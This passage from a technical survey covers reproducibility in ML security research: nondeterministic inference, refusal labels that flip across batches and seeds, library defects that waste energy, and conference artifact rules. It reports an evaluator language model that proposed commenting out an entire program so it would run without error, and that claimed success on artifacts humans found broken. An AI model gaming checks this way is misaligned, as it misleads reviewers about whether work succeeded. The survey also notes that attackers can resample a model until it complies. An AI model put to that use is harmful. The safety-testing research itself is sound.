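Thinking Machines achieved this by fixing the order of additions. For example, if the attention calculation has to combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four groups of 250 to occupy four cores, and into fewer groups when the GPU is busier. The batch-invariant kernel always uses groups of 256, which gives three full groups and one of 232. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which reduced its speed by about 20%. With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical.

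Making inference batch-invariant slows the whole system down. A test with 1,000 requests to one model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, which builds on the same kernels. In the hardest test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

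Making one request's output deterministic can also slow down requests that don't need repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling ten ordinary requests. Adding an eleventh that needed deterministic output forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

Newer methods add much less running time. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as normal, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The worst cases involved overloaded servers. Their own system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels but stops the engine from choosing between them according to the batch. It was 8–11% slower than normal on average. Qi and colleagues instead fix the batch size and the padded length of the prompts. One version of their method added less than 1% to the running time of ordinary PyTorch batching, but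 it doesn't guarantee the same answer at a different batch size.

The overhead of batch-invariant computation is low enough that a researcher can reasonably use it for a whole safety evaluation. It makes answers repeatable but not more accurate. Detent's guarantee covers only one combination of hardware, software and settings.

### Refusals in different batches

In a safety test, a change between refusing and complying matters more than a change in wording. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran the same prompts at temperature 0 under different batch conditions and compared the labels. The prompts included harmful requests and ordinary knowledge questions. If batching only disturbed the wording at random, the labels for both kinds of prompt should change about equally often.

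| Part of the study | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 31,410 scored answers from three models | 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels changed |
| More models | 127,224 records from 15 models | Safety labels changed in 0% to 2.39% of cases, depending on the model |
| Other prompts in the batch | 14,250 records | No overall effect detected |
| Batch-invariant kernels | 55 cases whose labels had changed earlier | 22 labels changed with standard vLLM, none with batch-invariant kernels |

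When a single reviewer checked the scorer for the first result, only 17 of the 63 apparent changes were real changes in behaviour. The others were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16%. This implies a base of roughly 10,600 cases, so the rate probably covers only part of the 31,410 answers. Nobody measured how often a second reviewer would agree with the first.

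In the larger sample, safety labels were also no longer more sensitive than capability labels, changing 0.94 times as often. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. The best predictor of unstable refusals was how often a model's text changed at all, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. Evaluators can use this rate as an easy way to find models that need closer testing.

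The third part varied the other prompts in the batch and detected no overall effect. It could reliably detect only an effect of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 29 times the corrected rate of 0.16%. The result therefore rules out a large effect but is weak evidence against one of the size already observed. Kadadekar could confirm that the prompts had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe answers, the opposite of the pattern in the larger sample.

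The kernel test gives the clearest evidence about the cause. If the kernels made no difference, each of the 22 changes would have been equally likely to occur with either version. Assuming that the cases were independent, the chance of all 22 occurring with the same version would be

$$2\times 0.5^{22}\approx 1\text{ in }2.1\text{ million}.$$

The rate of 22 in 55 doesn't apply to ordinary prompts, because Kadadekar chose cases that had already changed once. The test also covered only three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on one type of GPU.

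### Random sampling is a different source of variation

At temperatures above 0, the engine chooses each token at random, favouring those with higher logits. For two tokens with logits z_A and z_B at temperature T, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B}=e^{(z_A-z_B)/T}.$$

Suppose the only two candidate tokens, A and B, have logits of 24.625 and 24.5. At temperature 1, the engine picks A about 53% of the time and B about 47%. If a rounding difference swapped the two logits, A's share would fall to about 47%. At temperature 0, the same swap would reduce A's share from 100% to 0%. Rounding can therefore completely change a single answer while barely affecting how often the model gives each kind of answer. Sampling is part of how developers intend the model to work, and a safety test should measure its effects.

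A fixed seed gives a request the same random draws only if the engine assigns them consistently. When a whole batch shares one random number generator, the other prompts in the batch can change which draws a request receives. SGLang's deterministic mode avoids this by calculating the random numbers from each request's own seed. Even with identical draws, a rounding difference can change the chosen token.

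*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first released December 2025, revised October 2026) measured how much the choice of seed affects refusals. It tested four models on 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests for which the five labels were not all the same.

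| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

The seed should make no difference at temperature 0, so the 7.8% must have other causes. One is numerical variation, since Qwen 2.5 gave the same text all five times for only 154 of the 876 requests. Another is the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and gave mixed labels to the identical texts for nine of those 154 requests. The judge therefore caused the instability in at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 unstable requests.

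Part of the gap between Larsen's 7.8% and Kadadekar's 0.16% also comes from how the two studies counted. Larsen counted a request if any of its five answers got a different label, used three labels and had no human check.

Larsen estimated that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B misclassifies 7.6% of requests (7.5% in the revised tables), meaning that its label differs from the majority of 20 answers, with all four temperatures combined. At a fixed temperature, compared with the majority of five answers, the figure was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at 1.0.

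Sampling one answer per request can give an unbiased estimate of the average compliance rate over a large set, because errors in the two directions balance out on average. It is much less reliable for identifying which requests the model will refuse, which matters for security because an attacker can ask again. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. For half of these, an attacker would need about two attempts or fewer on average.

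### Random number generators

Recording the seed isn't enough to repeat an experiment in different software. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) compares the random number generators in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX, Keras, NumPy and related libraries. The libraries use different algorithms and different rules for choosing a seed when the user doesn't supply one. For example, JAX requires a seed, while Keras starts from a fixed default. A paper that reports "seed 42" therefore also needs to name the library and its version.

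Prabhu and colleagues also found that most libraries test whether a seed repeats the same numbers, but few test whether those numbers follow the intended distribution. A generator that produces the wrong distribution could still pass the first kind of test. Such a fault could affect randomized smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to an image many times and uses the model's answers to calculate a guaranteed level of robustness. The guarantee depends on the noise having the right distribution. The survey identifies weaknesses in the software but does not show that they changed any published robustness result.

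### How to tell a bug from noise

A difference that looks like random variation, or that appears only at some batch sizes, can come from a real bug. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. InfoQ (2025) reports that the bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. One bug made the code that selects the most probable tokens sometimes return completely wrong results at certain batch sizes.

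The first step is to run the same version several times on the same prompts, under the conditions of the real experiment, to measure how much the results vary without any change to the software. Researchers should also score some answers repeatedly, to separate the judge's variation from the model's. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the average of several sampled runs with error bars, or using 32-bit calculations for a single run at temperature 0.

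The next step is to compare the two versions on the same prompts, with the same batches and seeds. Unequal seeds can also create differences, as they probably did in the PyTorch study by Rivera-Landos and colleagues. For example, an attack tested on 1,000 prompts might succeed on 30 only with the old version and on 12 only with the new one. If each of those 42 differences were equally likely to favor either version, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the new version probably weakens the attack.

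If 22 results changed in one direction and 20 in the other, the success rate would hardly change, but there could still be a bug. The researcher should compare these 42 changes with the number of results that usually change between two runs of the old version. If that number is around 40, the new version adds little to the existing noise. If it is around five, something other than noise has changed the results.

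The point where two answers diverge can also indicate the cause. Rounding normally changes a token only when two candidates are nearly tied, so answers that consistently go wrong at the first token, as in AdversariaLLM's batched test of R2D2, suggest a software fault. When the difference is less obvious, a trusted reference can help. *DiFR* (2025) compares each generated token with the prediction of a trusted implementation that uses the same random seed. It detected simulated bugs and could identify a model running with 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

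Finally, the researcher should change only the suspected cause and see whether the difference disappears. Kadadekar's kernel test did this for batching, but it didn't show that the standard kernels were faulty, because two correct kernels can round differently. Repeating the calculation at higher precision helps to distinguish rounding from a bug, because rounding differences should shrink, while the effect of a mistake such as OpenRLHF's equal weighting of unequal batches would remain. Higher precision can also make the engine run different code that happens to avoid the bug, so it also helps to fix the suspected line at the original precision, then put the fault back and check that the difference returns.

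## Time and energy wasted by library defects

Some library defects waste time and energy without changing any result. Tests that compare outputs will still pass, and a researcher who re-runs the experiment will get the same answer with the same waste. Software can compute results nobody needs, keep a processor busy while it waits for others, or use a slower number format than the task requires. The wasted time can also affect security conclusions, because some researchers judge a model partly by how long it takes to break.

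### Performance bugs in older studies

Estimates of how common performance bugs are depend on how researchers looked for them. *Understanding Bugs in Multi-Language Deep Learning Frameworks* (2023) sorted 1,497 bugs in MXNet, PyTorch and TensorFlow by type and found 24 performance bugs (1.6%), 22 of them in PyTorch. In *An Empirical Study on Performance Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Makkouk, Kim and Chen searched 34,177 PyTorch and TensorFlow bug reports from before mid-2021 for relevant labels and words such as "slow", and flagged 2,261 (6.6%). Of the 160 flagged reports with a known fix, 19 turned out not to be about performance bugs.

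Performance bugs took a median of 20 days to fix, compared with 10 for other bugs, and the fixes were somewhat larger. Their share of TensorFlow's open bug reports grew from 4.8% in February 2016 to 13.9% five years later. *Characterizing Performance Bugs in Deep Learning Systems* (2021) looked instead at programs built with TensorFlow and Keras, and collected 238 performance bugs from 225 Stack Overflow posts.

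These studies could count only reported problems, and the survey by Tambon and colleagues suggested that many slowdowns go unreported. People are even less likely to report a defect that wastes energy without causing a delay.

### Comparing systems that do the same work

*Magneton* (Pan, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for wasted energy by comparing similar systems. An energy reading alone can't reveal waste, because a large matrix multiplication uses a lot of energy even with efficient code. But if two systems run the same model on the same input and one uses far more energy, the extra was probably avoidable. In one comparison, Hugging Face's Transformers used up to 2.97 times as much energy as SGLang.

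The code of two systems may look nothing alike, so Magneton compares operators, which are basic steps such as multiplying matrices or exchanging data between GPUs. One system might calculate three matrices separately, while another calculates them together and splits the result. Magneton records the data that passes between operators and finds points where both systems hold the same data. These points divide the two programs into matching pieces.

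Systems may also store the same data in a different order. Magneton therefore compares singular values, numbers that summarise a matrix and stay the same when its rows or columns change places. For example, the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

both have the singular values 3 and 1.

Magneton then measures the energy each piece uses. A GPU's built-in power reading updates only 10 to 50 times a second, and many operators finish in under a millisecond, so Magneton repeats each operator until the reading settles. For one operator, a physical meter measured 455 watts and Magneton measured 459, while Zeus, an existing energy profiler, measured 88.

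A 10% difference in energy use between matching pieces counts as possible waste if the version that uses less energy is at most 1% slower and its output differs by at most 1%. Repeated measurements of the same workload differed by no more than 3.2%, so a 10% gap is unlikely to be noise.

To find the cause, Magneton follows the chain of function calls that led to each GPU kernel and identifies the last function the two chains share. It reruns both programs and records where they take different branches inside that function. It then traces the variable that decided the branch back to its source, usually a setting or argument that a developer can change.

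The team tested nine systems:

- the frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX
- the language-model systems vLLM, SGLang, Transformers and Megatron-LM
- the image-generation systems Stable Diffusion and Diffusers

Magneton diagnosed 15 of 16 known defects collected from GitHub issues, forums and blog posts. (The paper's abstract reports that all 16 were diagnosed, but its results include one failure.) Fixing the 15 reduced energy use by 13.6% on average. The median was only 7.7%, because one fix that saved 58.8% raised the average.

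The tool also found eight new defects, seven of which developers have confirmed. Fixing them saved between 8.7% and 85.5% of the energy in the affected workloads. The largest saving came from changing a default math mode in PyTorch. In another case, Transformers used five kernels for a calculation that vLLM did with one, and the fix reduced the whole model's energy use by 14–17%. These workloads all triggered a defect, so the savings are weak evidence of how much energy an ordinary experiment wastes.

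Magneton needs a more efficient system to compare against, so it cannot detect waste that all the systems share. Similarly, when all the attack libraries returned the last image, comparing them could not reveal this shared defect. None of the nine systems is an attack library, so how much energy attack code wastes is still unknown.

### GPUs that finish early

One known defect concerns training on several GPUs. Each GPU processes its own share of the data, and after every batch the GPUs combine their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which requires all of them to take part. If one GPU ran out of data first, the others would wait for it forever.

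PyTorch's *Join* feature prevents this by making the finished GPU keep contributing zeros. The GPU still has to run the kernels that send these zeros, so it can't switch to its low-power idle state. Training takes no longer, because the other GPUs are still working through their data.

Suppose one GPU has 90 batches and another has 60, each batch takes a second, and a GPU draws 600 watts when busy and 100 when idle. If the second GPU stays equally busy after it finishes, the total is

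$$2\times90\times600=108{,}000\text{ joules}.$$

If it goes idle after 60 seconds, the total is

$$90\times600+60\times600+30\times100=93{,}000\text{ joules},$$

a saving of about 14%.

Pan and colleagues tested this on two GPUs whose batch counts differed by 33%. They wrote an alternative in which the finished GPU signals the other to continue without it. Training time and accuracy stayed the same, and total energy use fell by about 23%.

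The 23% saving is larger than the simple calculation allows, since the saving in the example would be under 17% even if an idle GPU used no power. Perhaps the remaining GPU also used less energy because it no longer had to exchange gradients. In the paper's main results, the saving for the same defect is only 7.0%, presumably on a different workload, so the 23% is better read as one measurement than as the share of energy usually wasted by *Join*.

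In a second case, Transformers used a PyTorch function that multiplies two matrices and adds a third in a single step, which should be more efficient than two steps. But for large matrices of 16-bit numbers, cuBLAS used a kernel that read more data from memory. The combined function used 10% more energy than the separate steps but again caused no delay, so someone looking for slow code would have had no reason to suspect it.

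### The price of a more precise default

Recent NVIDIA GPUs can multiply matrices faster by using TensorFloat-32 (TF32), a format that covers the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers but with fewer digits. PyTorch used TF32 for matrix multiplication by default until version 1.12, when its developers turned it off because of concerns about precision. Stable Diffusion kept the new default. Pan and colleagues found that this slowed it down and raised its energy use by 12.5%, even though image generation tolerates TF32's small errors.

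An ordinary 32-bit number stores 23 binary digits after the leading one, while TF32 stores ten. The gap between 1 and the next larger number is therefore

$$2^{-10}\approx0.001\text{ in TF32},\qquad 2^{-23}\approx0.00000012\text{ in the 32-bit format}.$$

The new default made the spacing 2¹³, or 8,192, times finer, giving users about seven significant decimal digits instead of three. With TF32, the GPU treats an input of 1.0004 as 1 before multiplying it, although it still adds the products in 32-bit precision.

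Whether the extra energy was wasted depends on the task. A slightly different shade in a generated picture hardly matters. PGD is more sensitive to rounding because of its sign function, so a researcher might reasonably use more energy to get more precision. Magneton checks how much the outputs differ, but someone who knows the application still has to decide whether the difference matters.

### When a slow attack makes a model look secure

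Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, judges models partly by the cost of attacking them relative to the cost of training them. The idea comes from cryptography, where an algorithm counts as broken if an attacker can defeat it in a fairly short time. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, define the measure, called the TRASH score, as

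$$\text{TRASH}=\frac{t_{\text{train}}}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

Here t_train is the training time divided by the number of training examples, and 𝔼[T] is the expected time an attack needs to make the model fail. The team assumes that the attacker and the model's builder use similar hardware and that cost is proportional to running time, so the ratio of the two times equals the ratio of their costs. If the score is well above 1, attacking the model costs much less than training it, and the team considers the model broken.

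Meyers and colleagues estimate 𝔼[T] with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. This lets them estimate how factors such as the perturbation size or the number of layers change the time to failure. A simpler estimate of 𝔼[T], which the thesis calls time-to-failure, is the total attack time divided by the number of failures.

Suppose training on 50,000 images takes 750 seconds, or 0.015 seconds per image. One library's attack fools the model on 100 images in 1 second, or 0.01 seconds per model failure. A second library finds the same adversarial examples but takes 2 seconds because it repeats some calculations.

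$$\text{first library: }\frac{0.015}{0.01}=1.5,\qquad\text{second library: }\frac{0.015}{0.02}=0.75$$

The same model looks twice as hard to break with the second library, and its score falls below 1. A framework bug that doubled both the training time and the attack time would leave the score unchanged.

A score of 0.75 would not make the model safe either. An attacker may need only one adversarial example, which takes 0.02 seconds to generate even with the slow library, while training the model took the builder 750 seconds. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance.

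All the attacks in their experiments came from ART, so any unnecessary work in that library made the models look more robust. A model's inference time also affects its score, because an attack has to run the model. Networks with more layers survived longer, but the team attributed this mainly to slower inference and concluded that extra depth did little for robustness itself. An inefficient forward pass could also make a model seem more robust than it is.

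Hardware raises a similar problem. In *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) compared three NVIDIA GPUs and found that a model's speed predicted its survival time about as strongly as the size of the perturbation did. Survival times were about 20% longer on the L4, at $0.81 an hour, than on the V100, at $2.55. The researchers suggest that the V100's extra precision only adds noise when the images have 8-bit pixel values.

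The evidence for that explanation is mixed. The statistical analysis included the model's speed as a separate factor, which makes it less likely that the L4 had an advantage only because it was slower. But robust accuracy hardly changed between GPUs, so the attacks fooled about as many images on each. An attacker with a copy of the model could also run it on a faster GPU than its owner uses. Evaluators using the score should therefore time the fastest correct attack they can find, just as they should use the strongest attack to measure robust accuracy.

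### What each measure of cost misses

Researchers commonly report wall time (elapsed clock time), passes through the model or arithmetic operations, and sometimes energy. Each measure misses some kinds of waste. In the table, arithmetic operations are the number needed for the model's own calculations, and energy is what the GPUs use.

| Defect | Wall time | Passes | Arithmetic operations | GPU energy |
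|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack makes extra backward passes | Visible | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| PyTorch uses full 32-bit precision where TF32 would do | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| A finished GPU keeps sending zeros | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| A kernel reads more memory than it needs to, without a delay | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| The CPU stays fully active while it waits for the GPU | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
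| The GPU sits idle because the CPU sends it work late | Visible | Hidden | Hidden | Mostly hidden |

Wall time is easy to measure, but it depends on the hardware and on how many machines share the work. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024) describe software that generates attacks in parallel on many processor cores or computers. Running attacks in parallel can produce the same adversarial examples much sooner without reducing the number of passes through the model.

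Counting passes, as AttackBench does, gives a fairer comparison of search methods on different machines, but it does not show when a pass is slow. Counting arithmetic operations, unlike counting passes, accounts for the size of the model, but researchers often estimate the number with a formula instead of measuring it. The formula gives the same number for TF32 and full precision, and it would have counted the micro-batches that DeepSpeed discarded as if they had contributed to training.

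Measuring GPU energy reveals the most defects in the table, but it leaves out the rest of the computer. The one known defect that Magneton missed wasted CPU energy. A PyTorch setting made the CPU check repeatedly whether the GPU had finished, which prevented the CPU from saving power. A meter for the whole machine could have detected this. Energy use also varies between GPU models, so two papers' figures are hard to compare unless both name their hardware.

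Measuring time, energy and the number of passes together can help locate a fault. If two libraries run the same attack with the same number of passes on the same GPU, but one takes twice as long, the waste lies inside the passes or between them. If the slower library also uses about twice as much energy, the GPU is probably doing unnecessary work or waiting without going idle. If it uses only slightly more, the GPU is probably idle for much of the time, and the fault is more likely to be in the code that prepares its work. Toolkits with built-in resource tracking, such as AdversariaLLM, make some of these comparisons easier.

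## Re-running published studies and the rules adopted since

When outsiders try to re-run published security research, the code usually fails to run, and occasionally it runs but gives a different result. In response, conferences have required authors to release their code and keep it online. These rules address missing files and dead links, but most silent bugs would still go undetected, because a faulty program can run without errors and give the published result every time.

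### Ten years of security papers

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) conducted the first large survey of reproducibility in machine-learning security, *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*. They collected 744 papers published between 2013 and 2022 at four leading security conferences (CCS, IEEE S&P, NDSS and USENIX Security). They included any paper whose researchers trained their own model, so the sample covers malware detectors and password guessers as well as attacks on models. Only 298 of the papers (40%) had public code.

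The team followed each artifact's instructions and spent up to an hour repairing code that failed. They trained models for at most ten hours, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

| Outcome | Artifacts | Share of 298 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not run | 166 | 56% |
| Ran, but lacked parameters, files or outputs | 66 | 22% |
| Ran and gave the published result | 59 | 20% |
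| Ran and gave a different result | 11 | 4% |

(The paper's counts for the four conferences add up to 302, so the shares exceed 100%.)

Software packages caused the most problems. Many artifacts did not name the versions they needed, and some papers from as late as 2022 relied on an obsolete version of TensorFlow. Other artifacts lacked files or gave no usable output. One program meant to demonstrate a speed-up printed only "DONE!", and another needed data from a $1,000 oscilloscope. The one-hour limit means the 56% measures how easily an outsider can run the code. A patient expert would probably have got more of it to run, just as Shah and colleagues managed to reproduce deep-learning bug reports.

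Of the 70 artifacts that produced a number that could be compared with the published one, 59 matched it. A match doesn't show that the published result was right, as Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote: "Bad code that leads to erroneous claims will propagate throughout a reproducibility study."

The 5% margin would also hide small bugs. If the margin is relative to the published figure, any result from 49.3% to 54.5% would count as reproducing a robust accuracy of 51.9%. Suri's repair of a data loader changed robust accuracy by about half a percentage point, so an artifact with either version of the loader would have passed.

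### The VeriGauge attempt

*Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (Moulton, McCully and Hastings, 2024) describes a much longer attempt to reproduce the results of a single study, a survey of certified robustness. Certified robustness programs try to prove that no change within the perturbation budget can fool a model on a given image. The survey came with VeriGauge, a toolkit that runs many of these programs.

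1. The team started with a modern graphics card, an RTX 4090, and a recent version of Linux running inside Windows. VeriGauge's installation script relied on outdated sources, so they had to find four packages by hand.
2. One Python package would not install because its setup file contained a line written for Python 2. They corrected the line themselves.
3. VeriGauge uses a part of TensorFlow that version 2 no longer has. TensorFlow 1 does not support Python 3.8 or later, so they installed Python 3.7 next to the system's own version.
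4. VeriGauge could not use the graphics card, because the driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software were too new for it. The survey had used a GTX 1080 for its tests on handwritten digits, so the team found an old computer with that card and set it up from scratch.
5. On the old computer, a command that ran seven verification methods used up all the memory. The team raised the memory limit from 8 to 16 gigabytes and then added 64 gigabytes of disk space as overflow. The program got further, but then tried to reserve 18.5 gigabytes on a graphics card that had eight.
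6. They ran one method on one type of network instead, and this worked. In the end, 16 of the survey's tests ran "more or less successfully".

A container might have spared them the first three steps. It packages a program with its libraries and settings, so users don't have to set these up themselves. But it still depends on the host computer's graphics driver, and it can't add memory to the graphics card.

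Moulton and colleagues compared five accuracy figures with the published ones. Three were within a percentage point, and the other two were lower, at 78% instead of 83.27% and 28% instead of 35.87%. The team suggests that software changes may have caused these gaps and that the gaps could point to weaknesses under attack.

The figures don't support that much. They measure accuracy on unaltered images, so they don't test the survey's findings on certified robustness. All five new figures are also whole percentages, as they would be if the test used only 100 images. In that case the standard error of the lowest figure would be about

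$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3587\times0.6413}{100}}\approx4.8\text{ points},$$

and the gap of 7.9 points would be only 1.6 standard errors. The other large gap would be 1.4 standard errors. A smaller set of test images could therefore explain both without any fault in the software. Running the same network on the full test set would settle the question.

### Code that runs but tests the wrong thing

Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, also checked whether artifacts that ran had demonstrated what they were supposed to. The audit covers research that uses language models to confirm software vulnerabilities, for example by writing a program that triggers a known flaw. Chen could access artifacts for 59 of 104 such papers. Two more papers had artifacts online at the first check, but their temporary links, used for anonymous peer review, expired before Chen could download the files.

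Chen ran 18 of the 59 artifacts on a clean system. Ten completed their workflow, and an eleventh did so after a small repair to its environment. The other seven failed, mainly because they lacked a usable list of dependencies or needed outside services or data. With only 18 artifacts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate without repairs runs from about 34% to 75%. The audit therefore can't show whether artifacts have improved since the earlier survey, which also covered different research and used different rules.

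A benchmark from one of the papers contains 102 cases, each meant to reproduce one vulnerability from the CVE catalogue. In 58 cases, the CVE number in the script differed from the one on the folder, and at least some of these scripts tested a different flaw from the one they were supposed to test.

Chen then took 30 cases that had appeared to work and ran them against software that should have contained the fix. The "vulnerability" still appeared in 20 of them. One program meant to show a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL crashed the library by passing it an empty value, which also crashed the repaired version. Some of the 20 may be failures of the control, because a few of the supposedly repaired systems came from old package archives that did not contain the fix. Chen calls the results exploratory, and they come from a single benchmark.

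The method would also suit attack libraries. An attack with a perturbation budget of zero should fool a model only on images it already misclassifies. If the attack succeeds on any other images, either the library is exceeding the budget or the model's predictions are unstable.

### Language models as reviewers

Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, tested whether language models could do part of this work, treating the 2023 survey's verdicts as correct. One model predicted from the paper and instructions whether the code would run, and another then tried to install and run it.

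Together, the two models agreed with the human verdict on 72.2% of 126 papers. This is no better than always answering "no", which would have scored 73.8% because 73.8% of the artifacts in the sample did not run.

In a larger test, the second model set up 23 of 82 runnable artifacts (28%). It also reported success on 46 artifacts that the survey had counted as not running. Some of these may be real repairs, but during development the model once proposed commenting out an entire program, which would have let the program finish without an error but do nothing. Both models date from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

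### Recording what a reproducer had to work out

Newer models do much better. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four of them could reproduce 1,029 measurements from 36 machine-learning papers, mostly outside security. With the released code alone, the models reproduced an average of 76.4% of the measurements.

The test is easier than the 2023 survey in one respect. Five people had first tried to reproduce each of 1,463 measurements, and the team kept only the 70% for which their results were compatible with the published figure. These five results also set the range that the models had to hit:

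$$\bar{x}\pm\max\left(2.78\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}},\;0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right)$$

Here x̄ is the average of the five human results and s is their standard deviation. If the average accuracy is 80% and the standard deviation is 0.5 points, a model's result has to lie between about 78.5% and 81.5%. This rule is better than a fixed 5% because the range widens as the experiment's results vary more. It still can't detect a library bug that affected the paper and all five people, since the bug would move every result by the same amount.

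ReproBridge's main idea is that anyone who gets an experiment working should share more than the numerical result. In the main test, Claude Opus 5 went through each paper and produced repaired code, an installation procedure, scripts that launch each experiment, and a guide that explains every decision. New sessions of the four models then tried again with this material. Their average success rate rose to 92.6%, and model fees fell by 19.7%. The weakest model improved most, from 67.6% to 90.8%, while Opus 5 improved from 89.2% to 94.7%.

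Keeping the working files helps even without the extra documents. In a smaller test, one model reproduced 73.9% of measurements with the original code, 81.2% with the leftover code, scripts and logs from an earlier attempt, and 93.0% with the full package.

The process also found a silent bug. One paper's released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label, so the program ran but calculated a validation loss of 8.898. After ReproBridge corrected the labels, the loss was 2.288, close to the published 2.303. The published result was evidently sound, and only the released code was faulty. Re-running an artifact is good at finding this kind of bug because the paper provides a correct number to compare with, but it would not have revealed the bug if the published result had contained the same mistake.

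With the better documentation, 813 failures across the four models became successes, but 136 successes became failures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the process can preserve wrong choices or introduce new ones.

### What the conferences require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that runs many computing conferences, awards badges to papers whose artifacts pass a review. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* lists three groups of badges. "Artifacts Available" covers access to the artifact, "Artifacts Evaluated" covers its quality, and "Results Validated" means that someone other than the authors has obtained the results. The last group distinguishes results "reproduced" with the authors' artifact from results "replicated" with an independent one.

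Badges on older papers are easy to misread because ACM has since swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated". ACM announced the change in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) and said it would update the web page of each affected paper, but not the paper itself. An old PDF may therefore carry a "replicated" badge for what ACM now calls reproduction.

The original rules, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), let each conference organise its own reviews and recommend making them optional for authors. A "functional" artifact must be documented, complete and able to run, and include suitable evidence of verification and validation. Validated results need to agree only within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, as long as the differences don't alter the paper's main claims. An artifact that fails simply gets no badge.

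USENIX Security can reject a paper over its artifacts. The preliminary call for its 2027 symposium requires every submission to include an Open Science appendix that lists the artifacts or explains why the authors can't share them. Authors have three days after the paper deadline to upload their files and can't change them afterward. If the artifacts can be made public, the conference accepts the paper only on condition that the authors release them, and its Artifact Evaluation Committee checks that they are available.

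Under the 2026 rules, at least two committee members review each artifact. The files must be in a permanent archive such as Zenodo, and GitHub does not qualify. USENIX warns that it will reject a paper if its authors withhold artifacts without a satisfactory reason, and will withdraw acceptance if they later restrict access to material that isn't sensitive.

These rules concern availability. In both years, authors choose whether the committee also checks that the code works and reproduces the published results. The 2027 call lists "No Replication submissions" among its changes from the previous edition, which removes a route for publishing the kind of study most likely to expose a library bug.

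The other leading security conferences appear to ask for less. IEEE S&P strongly encouraged artifact submissions for accepted papers in 2026, and NDSS allows them for 2027. Both have committees that review submitted artifacts. The 2026 sample paper for CCS includes an Open Science appendix.

According to secartifacts, a website with artifact rules for security conferences, reviewers for the 2026 Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS) must check that results meet the expectations the authors set before awarding a "reproduced" badge. If the full experiment takes too long, authors also supply a simplified version with less data or fewer repetitions. Under a set of rules from 2023, also on secartifacts, an "available" badge did not require the code to work or be correct.

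NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, relies on a checklist instead of a committee that runs code. In the 2025 edition, authors had to answer questions about code and data availability, experimental settings, error bars and computing resources. Reviewers saw the answers, and the organisers could reject a paper without review if the checklist was missing. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason, so the checklist encouraged these practices without requiring them.

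The maintainers of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, run the same attack on each model. They specify the exact library versions to use and mark entries whose evaluation may be unreliable, so that readers know to try other attacks.

### How long a badge stays true

Olszewski and colleagues followed the published instructions for 19 papers that had earned USENIX badges in 2022, and agreed with the badges for 15 of them. Most of the disagreements came from missing permissions or packages that had changed since the review. Artifacts that had gone through a USENIX review worked more often than others, but the reviews were voluntary, so careful authors may have been more likely to apply.

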